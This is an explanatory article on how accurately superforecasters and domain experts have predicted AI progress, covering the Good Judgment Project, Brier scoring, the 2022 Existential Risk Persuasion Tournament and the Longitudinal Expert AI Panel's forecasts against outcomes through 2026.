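# How well superforecasters have predicted AI progress

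## Who are superforecasters, and how are their forecasts scored?

Superforecasters are people who predicted world events more accurately than almost everyone else in a forecasting tournament. Entrants state probabilities, such as a 15% chance that a government falls before June, and the organisers later score them against what happened. Most of the questions on which superforecasters built their reputation concerned politics, war and economics. Since 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate long-run dangers to humanity, researchers have also asked superforecasters how fast artificial intelligence will advance and how much harm it may do. The reason to take their AI forecasts seriously is their record on the earlier questions, which were of a different kind.

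### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments in which five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events the agency chose. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

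At the end of each year, Tetlock and colleagues selected the best 2% of forecasters and put them to work together. The first group started in 2012, with 60 people in five teams of 12. The researchers had informally asked other experts what to expect, and some warned that the selected forecasters had been lucky and would fall back towards the average.

Superforecasters remained more accurate than the other groups in the tournament's second year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared the groups using an error score on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For forecasts made in the first week of a question, superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other groups between 0.38 and 0.46. By the last week, superforecasters averaged 0.07 and the others between 0.16 and 0.26. AI Impacts, a research group that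 studies the future of AI, reviewed the project's evidence and reported that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. About 2% would have kept it by luck alone.

It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from talent and how much from how the project treated them. They received a flattering title and unusually keen teammates, and they revised their forecasts more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in the regular teams. Tetlock and colleagues asked how well the same people would have done without the label, but left the answer to future experiments. A later paper from the project, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, concluded that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created". An AI survey that collects a single forecast about 2030 therefore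 gets the talent without the months of revision. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that accurate forecasters scored higher on intelligence, open-mindedness and political knowledge. There is no particular reason to expect the advantage in political knowledge to carry over to machine learning.

Tetlock has said that the project beat a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25% to 30%, even though the market's traders had classified information. This well-known result has circulated as a win for superforecasters over professional analysts, which overstates it. Arb Research's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* at first described it that way too, but later credited the project's best aggregation method, a statistical blend of many people's forecasts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of the company that grew out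 of the project, conceded that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion.

### What the tournament asked

IARPA's questions covered topics such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. A superforecaster told AI Impacts that the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer was between 10% and 90%.

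Questions about AI often run for years, sometimes decades, and many are about how much a fast-rising quantity will rise. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast well that far ahead. In his book *Superforecasting*, which AI Impacts quotes, Tetlock conceded that nobody has shown an ability to forecast politics or the economy a decade ahead, except for what he called "the excruciatingly obvious". In his earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. In the tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, but 300 days is still less than a year. AI Impacts thought that the project's good forecasting habits would probably carry over to other subjects, but acknowledged that the project's data don't directly show how predictable advanced AI is. The superforecaster it interviewed guessed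 that falling hardware prices are fairly easy to forecast and that the appearance of new technologies is very difficult to forecast.

Long-range questions also make it harder to choose the forecasters. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), the project could rank people because each season lasted about nine months and settled more than 100 questions. That procedure can't be used with questions that take a decade to settle, so the superforecasters who answer long-range questions about AI have qualified on other questions that settled sooner.

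### Good Judgment Inc, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

Two organisations now work with superforecasters, and Tetlock helped build both. One is Good Judgment Inc, a company that the project's team spun out of the tournament. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, it makes its money from consulting, training workshops and access to its forecasters. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* says there are nearly 200 of them. The company finds new ones among the top performers on Good Judgment Open, its public forecasting site, which has more than 100,000 users.

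The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a research organisation that aims, among other things, to write good questions about complex, long-run topics. Tetlock is its chief scientist. FRI ran the XPT, and it runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts, and ForecastBench, which compares the forecasting of AI systems with that of superforecasters. According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP's superforecasters came from the top 2% of forecasters in the original IARPA tournament and from people Good Judgment Inc has certified since. The same person may forecast for both organisations, but FRI's published forecasts are not Good Judgment Inc's, and the two organisations sometimes disagree in public.

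Metaculus, a rival forecasting platform, pays a group of "Pro Forecasters" who often appear in comparisons between people and AI. Good Judgment Inc says they are not superforecasters, a word it has registered as a trademark. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, an essay in the company's newsletter, Hatch argues that superforecasting is a team-based process that pools the judgments of a diverse, trained group, and not just skill at forecasting. Candidates must answer at least 100 questions on Good Judgment Open before the company will consider certifying them. Metaculus replied that each of its Pros has forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, and the median Pro on more than 900. It also estimated that all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform.

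Metaculus seems to have the stronger argument on length of record. Hatch's point about the process still stands, since a different method of selection and teamwork could produce different forecasts. Neither argument shows which group is more accurate. Testing that would require both groups to answer the same questions at the same time. Until then, results for Metaculus Pros are weak evidence about superforecasters, and vice versa.

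### From a question to a forecast

A forecasting question needs rules, written in advance, for deciding the answer. Forecasters call settling a question its resolution, and the details of the rules can affect a forecast more than the subject does. For instance, FRI asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on FRI's survey, checked the institute's rules and found that at least two years must pass after a solution is published. Even a correct proof published in 2026 could therefore not count by the end of 2027. He put the chance at 2%, a forecast that reflects the waiting period more than AI's ability.

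Many superforecasters begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar events happened in the past. On 1 September 2011, forecasters in the IARPA tournament were asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Such clashes had occurred in roughly one four-month period out of five, so the best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without a clash.

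With AI, it is often unclear which past events are similar, and each choice of comparison leads to a different starting number. Mathematicians have solved one Millennium problem since the institute announced the prizes in 2000, which suggests a rate of about one every 25 years. Mayland rejected that figure because the problems are about a century old on average, and by that count progress has been much slower. He said he did not know whether AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) would be a better guide.

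Researchers usually report a group's view as its median forecast, the middle one when the forecasts are ranked. If five people forecast 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5%, while the mean is 16.4%. Using the median keeps one careless answer from distorting the result, but it also hides the 60% forecast, which may have come from someone who knew something the others didn't.

### The Brier score

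The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

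Some sources use a scale from 0 to 2. They add the squared error on "it happens" to the squared error on "it does not happen", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5. IARPA scored its tournament this way, including the second-year figures above. On a 0-to-1 scale, the superforecasters' 0.25 and 0.07 would be 0.125 and 0.035. IARPA also averaged scores over the days a question stayed open, which rewards people who correct themselves early.

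Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster can't reduce the first term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second term is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

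If one of 20 unlikely events happens, a forecaster who gave each event a 5% chance scores 0.0025 on each of the 19 that did not happen and 0.9025 on the one that did, for an average of 0.0475. A second forecaster, who gave each event a 20% chance, scores 0.04 on each of the 19 and 0.64 on the other, for an average of 0.07. The first forecaster has the better (lower) average, although the second was less wrong about the event that happened. The first deserves the better score because one in 20 is exactly 5%.

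The ranking depends on how many surprises there are:

| Events that happen, out of 20 | Average score for saying 5% | Average score for saying 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.0925 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1375 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.2275 | 0.19 |

The low forecaster falls behind when there are three surprises. In a mixed set of political questions, surprises in Harare and Rome are mostly unrelated, so some of the errors cancel. Questions about AI are more closely related. If the technology improves faster than a forecaster expects, milestones in mathematics, programming and spending may all arrive early, and that single misjudgment worsens the forecaster's score on every one of them.

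The South China Sea question shows that a sensible method can produce a badly wrong forecast. On 11 December 2011 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. The project's trained teams scored 1.44, where 2 is the worst possible score, while untrained people working alone did better at 1.31. Mellers and colleagues treated the case as an example of inherent uncertainty. It was one of 199 questions, so it had little effect on the teams' overall record.

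Averaging scores across subjects can hide a systematic error about one of them. Suppose a forecaster averages 0.05 on 95 political questions and gives a 10% chance to each of five AI milestones, all of which arrive. The forecaster scores 0.81 on each milestone but averages 0.088 over all 100 questions, far better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. On the five AI questions alone, answering 50% would have scored much better than the forecaster did.

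## What did superforecasters predict about AI in 2022, and what happened?

In the XPT, which FRI ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters on average gave a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI systems went on to make on three benchmarks and at a mathematics olympiad, while experts gave it 24.6%. But across all the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

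### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some accounts reverse the last two figures. Only some of the experts specialized in AI, while others worked in fields such as nuclear weapons and biological threats. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, lists nine AI specialists for one of the main questions about AI's future and five for another.

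Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate online teams, and later merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. After each round of argument, everyone could submit new individual forecasts. The process had four stages, and people typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). That paper reports 59 questions, while FRI reports 172, presumably because many questions asked for separate forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050.

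The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for writing explanations that persuaded others and for predicting what other participants would forecast, since forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades. Few participants changed their minds despite the bonuses. Former participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format, which relied on written threads. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details and had to rely on his notes. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may not be typical of the original group.

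Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

### The warning from Steinhardt's contest

XPT participants had some reason to expect surprises. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest to predict AI scores on four benchmarks, two of which the XPT also used.

One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from math contests for strong high-school students, without answer choices. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that the best model scored about 7% when researchers introduced the benchmark in January 2021. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. The other was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. Guessing would score 25%, and an expert in each subject would score about 90%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020.

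Steinhardt's forecasters predicted that by 30 June 2022 the best scores would be 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual scores were 50.3% and 68%, both far into the upper tails of the forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a test of recognising videos, and somewhat slower on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

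Google published the MATH result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. An average of expected scores is a poor guide when scores rise in jumps, but the forecasters' more serious mistake was to give a jump almost no probability.

These forecasters were a different group from the XPT's. Steinhardt recruited them through Hypermind, a forecasting platform, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, but they had not been selected through the Good Judgment Project. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. Steinhardt did not think this limit excused the miss, because he had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record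 and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety had no limit on its range, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even in 2026.

Steinhardt was even more cautious than the forecasters. When the contest began, he was surprised that they expected AI to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025.

### Four forecasts that were too low

Forecasters in the XPT predicted the best scores in 2024 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. They also predicted the year an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students.

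In their first forecasts for the MATH benchmark, the superforecasters saw only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Minerva had already reached 50% when they made these forecasts. Steinhardt thought they had overlooked that result, perhaps because they ran short of time in the first stage.

The superforecasters later raised their forecasts. By then, at least one participant knew about the 2021 contest and cited it to teammates as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Their final forecasts were still lower than those of the AI experts, whose median forecast for 2024 was 80%. By June 2023, the best score under a rule that barred models from using a calculator was 69.6%. Soon afterwards, a paper reported a score of 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code.

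GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023. An XPT participant who commented on Steinhardt's review had declined to answer the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. So some of the most useful evidence already existed during the tournament, but most participants had no access to it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of its 2025 accuracy report, gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

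| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) summary gives these probabilities without showing how they were calculated. They make most sense as the share of each group's forecast at or beyond the actual result. For many questions about quantities, participants gave five numbers, which FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists as their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile for a score is 70% and the 95th is 90%, and the result is 80%. A straight line between the two points puts the result at the 85th percentile, so the forecaster gave a 15% chance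 to a score of at least 80%.

This kind of calculation is least reliable at the extremes. The superforecasters' 2.3% figure for the Olympiad lies outside the range that the five numbers cover, so it depends on an assumption about the shape of the forecast's tail. It is safer to read the figure as "less than 5%".

The Olympiad question asked for a date, so it could resolve by mid-2025 only if an AI system had won by then. If AI systems had failed in 2025, the question would have stayed open and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their caution. Excluding this question raises the superforecasters' average to 12% and the experts' to 30%.

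The three benchmarks are fairly strong evidence that superforecasters expected too little progress. Over many questions, well-judged forecasts would give an average chance of about 50% to at least as much progress as occurred. If the three benchmarks were unrelated, good forecasters would average 12% or less, as the superforecasters did, only about once in 120 attempts. But a better language model tends to raise all three scores together. If the scores were perfectly correlated, an average that low would occur about once in eight attempts. The true odds are somewhere in between, so the evidence is weaker than three separate misses would be. The experts' average of 30% would not be very surprising on either assumption.

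### The other resolved questions

The AI questions were a small part of what FRI scored. By mid-2025, it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, which also covered renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles of forecasters, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

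Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

However, individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. FRI explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores changed quickly. A no-change forecast made in October 2022 would have put the MATH score at about 50%, and models had easily passed that by the following summer. The rules' success across all the questions therefore doesn't show that predicting no change was a good way to forecast AI.

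Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than being an expert or a superforecaster did. The participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median works well when some people guess too high and others too low, but it helps little when most of a group errs in the same direction, as the superforecasters did on AI.

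Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

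On these two climate questions and all four AI questions, superforecasters expected less technological progress than the experts did. This made them more accurate than the experts about climate technology but less accurate about AI. It may partly explain why the two groups had similar overall accuracy, although FRI's summary does not break the scores down by subject.

FRI had also hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose estimates of long-run danger to trust, but it found no clear link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run danger.

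### What the 2030 questions will test

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. They cover American spending on computing research, labour force participation in rich countries, global temperature, and electricity from wind and solar power. Some concern AI's effects on the economy, about which the benchmark results provide little evidence.

One AI forecast for 2030 already looked poor within a year. Participants predicted how much anyone would spend on computing for the largest single AI experiment. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters and experts both expected only about $100 million to $180 million by 2030. The blog forecast in 2023 that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. FRI reported in 2023 that the tournament's forecast for 2024 was already wrong. A reader who checked the charts in FRI's full report found that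 experts started much higher than superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after the two groups talked, while superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. Discussion seems to have made the experts less accurate on this question.

Superforecasters and AI experts also predicted when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports a median date of 2060 from superforecasters and 2046 from AI experts. The superforecasters' 90% range began in 2035 and the experts' in 2029, so such a system in 2030 would fall within the experts' range but not the superforecasters'. The question could also stay open because a company with a very capable model may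 have no interest in teaching it an old video game.

The most quoted of the 2030 questions is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Making one person the judge avoids a long argument about definitions, but the outcome depends on what Bostrom thinks AGI means and whether he chooses to say that it exists.

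Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and AI experts at 9%. The 9% comes from only five people, and the median for experts of all kinds was 3%. For 2050, superforecasters gave 20.5% and AI experts 46%. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers fell by 42%, while the spread among the few AI experts roughly tripled.

The wording of the question seems to have affected the forecasts a good deal. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as deeply. That is lower than the chance superforecasters had given to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists, though the survey's definition was probably stricter than the one they expected Bostrom to use. But in the same survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least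 an even chance, while about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, so some of them may not have had a settled view.

The Brier scores of superforecasters and AI experts won't differ much whatever Bostrom answers. If he says yes by 2030, superforecasters will score 0.98 and AI experts 0.83, both very poor. If he doesn't, both groups will score less than 0.01.

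## How have their AI forecasts since 2022 turned out?

Since 2022, AI models have mostly improved faster than superforecasters expected, as they did on the XPT's benchmarks. Superforecasters came closer on AI's practical effects, which have been smaller than the test scores might suggest.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from FRI. Few of Good Judgment Inc's resolved AI questions seem to be public. The company also hosts AI questions on its public site, Good Judgment Open. One of them, *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), ran from July to November and concerned a contest of abstract puzzles on which people scored far higher than AI systems. Anyone can forecast on the site, so its crowd's accuracy is poor evidence about superforecasters.

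### Virology tests and laboratory work

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for its study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked them when a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025.

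FRI says that superforecasters and experts both expected such capabilities around 2030, but it doesn't give a separate date for superforecasters. Since o3 reached the threshold within months of the survey, the respondents had misjudged existing models as much as future ones.

The mistake also affects their estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Anyone who gave both estimates had a reason to raise the first as soon as the o3 result came out. But experts also thought that safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

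Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, overestimating what novices could do with an LLM's help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomized trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three were completed by 6.6% of those who had only the internet (about five people) and 5.2% of those who also had LLMs (about four), so the LLMs made no measurable difference.

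Superforecasters had predicted success rates of 8% without LLMs and 16% with them, while virologists had predicted 30% and 40%. The superforecasters were the most accurate group, but they still expected LLMs to double the success rate. With so few respondents, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A model that can answer virologists' questions may be of little use to a beginner in the lab. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how well models could answer such questions and overestimated how much this would help in practice.

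### LEAP's forecasts and the outcomes

LEAP began in June 2025 and asks the same panel new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. FRI also surveys about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. LEAP therefore allows a better comparison of superforecasters with AI experts than the XPT, in which fewer than ten AI specialists answered some of the main questions.

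For questions about quantities, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning, and 47% of superforecasters' explanations ran to over 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. The two groups' forecasts were mostly similar, but where they differed, experts usually expected more progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), however, superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved American drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%.

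Some of the forecasts can already be compared with events. Todd (2026), who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, did this for a number of questions in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Forecasting Research Institute has published other comparisons, including *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

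Two of the questions concern benchmarks. FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) contains difficult programming problems. A third question uses the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, in this case 80%.

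| Question | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | – | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | – | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% (FRI) or 53% (Todd) around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
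| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 4% | 5.7% |

Two of the gaps in the table are there because FRI's summaries often give only the experts' median. For AI-assisted work, Todd gives one figure for most forecasters, so it appears in both columns.

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath. AI passed the score that experts had expected for 2030 about four years early, and fewer than a quarter of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical superforecaster probably expected less than a third of the score that AI reached by September.

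The programming result is imprecise because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on FRI's post. GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five, and Todd's 53% would mean eight. Both figures are far above the 14% that experts expected for 2026. But a quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030, so they expected rapid progress that the group's median does not reflect.

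Revenue has also exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast AI progress. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion a year in that month.

The superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours for METR's time horizon is still open. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which doubled that. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of the year and thought in October that it was on track. If he is right, the superforecasters' forecast will be too low by almost half.

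Forecasters had a better excuse for their error on AI-assisted work, because FRI gave them a baseline that was probably too low. Relying on an early version of an economics paper, FRI told them that AI assisted 2% of American work hours in late 2024. The revised paper gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters who predicted 4% for the end of 2025 therefore thought they were predicting a doubling, but the true figure had probably reached that level a year earlier.

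Any tally made before the questions close is also biased towards finding forecasts that were too low. If a quantity only rises, a forecast can be proved too low at any time, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. This may exaggerate the overall pattern in Todd's list, but it can't explain why a score forecast for 2030 was reached in 2026.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The gap between the public and the experts is clear. The public's median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 50%. Todd ranks superforecasters below experts based on smaller differences, and on METR's measure the superforecasters' median was six minutes higher than the experts'.

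Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that they were right. This was a fairly easy prediction, because a forecast of no change would have done just as well over 18 months. Still, the result suggests that the panel was right to separate the question of whether models would improve from the question of whether they would transform the economy.

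### A misreported question

FRI initially misdescribed one of LEAP's most quoted results. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and FRI asked them what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. The average expert answered 23%, but the original white paper by Murphy and colleagues reported this as the chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario.

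A panelist's own probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose she sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect the share to be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%.

The blogger titotal explained the problem at length, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. FRI had asked about the panel because it can count votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. But we still can't tell what respondents had in mind. At least one superforecaster misread the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% is weak evidence of what anyone believed about rapid progress. The error doesn't affect the benchmark or revenue questions.

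### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median probability of this happening by 2030 was 20.5% among superforecasters and 20.4% among experts. The experts gave 10% for 2027.

A solution came much sooner than most forecasters expected. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI solved one of the problems, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

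AI researchers had been even more cautious than LEAP's panelists. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

Yet the question remains open. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Even if the September solution counted as published immediately, the institute could not recognise it before September 2028, so the 2027 version of the question will almost certainly resolve as no.

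Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, and he will get a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0004 when the question resolves no. The experts' 10% will score 0.01. But a reader who took Mayland's 2% as the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2027 would have been badly misled. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027 and now calls that forecast "woefully off", though it will score 0.0049 under the official rules.

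In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, Mayland gave the event a 40% chance by 2030 and 80% by 2040. To count by the end of 2030, a solution must appear by the end of 2028, so his forecast implied at least a 40% chance of one within about three years. The biggest influence on his forecast was a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year or so from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Press reports later suggested that Hassabis meant the Navier–Stokes problem. Forecasters who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

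The group's 20.5% is harder to interpret, because it combines the chance of a solution with the chance that the institute recognises it in time. A forecaster who saw a 60% chance of a solution by 2028, and a one-in-three chance that the institute would then recognise it in time, would answer 20%. Someone who thought a solution only 20% likely but was sure of timely recognition would give the same answer, even though the first forecaster predicted AI progress much better.

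The resolution in 2030 may not distinguish them either. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem settled so far, came more than seven years after the proof was published. With the same delay, the institute would recognise the September solution in 2033 or later. Superforecasters would then get a good score for 2030 even though the problem had been solved four years earlier.

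### Spring 2026: superforecasters move ahead of experts

By LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, superforecasters no longer predicted slower progress than experts on every major question. They expected a model to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts' median forecast was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did. FRI defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all the economically useful non-physical work in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, superforecasters' median date was 2047 and experts' was 2050. The superforecasters' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance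 by 2047, half of the 80%.

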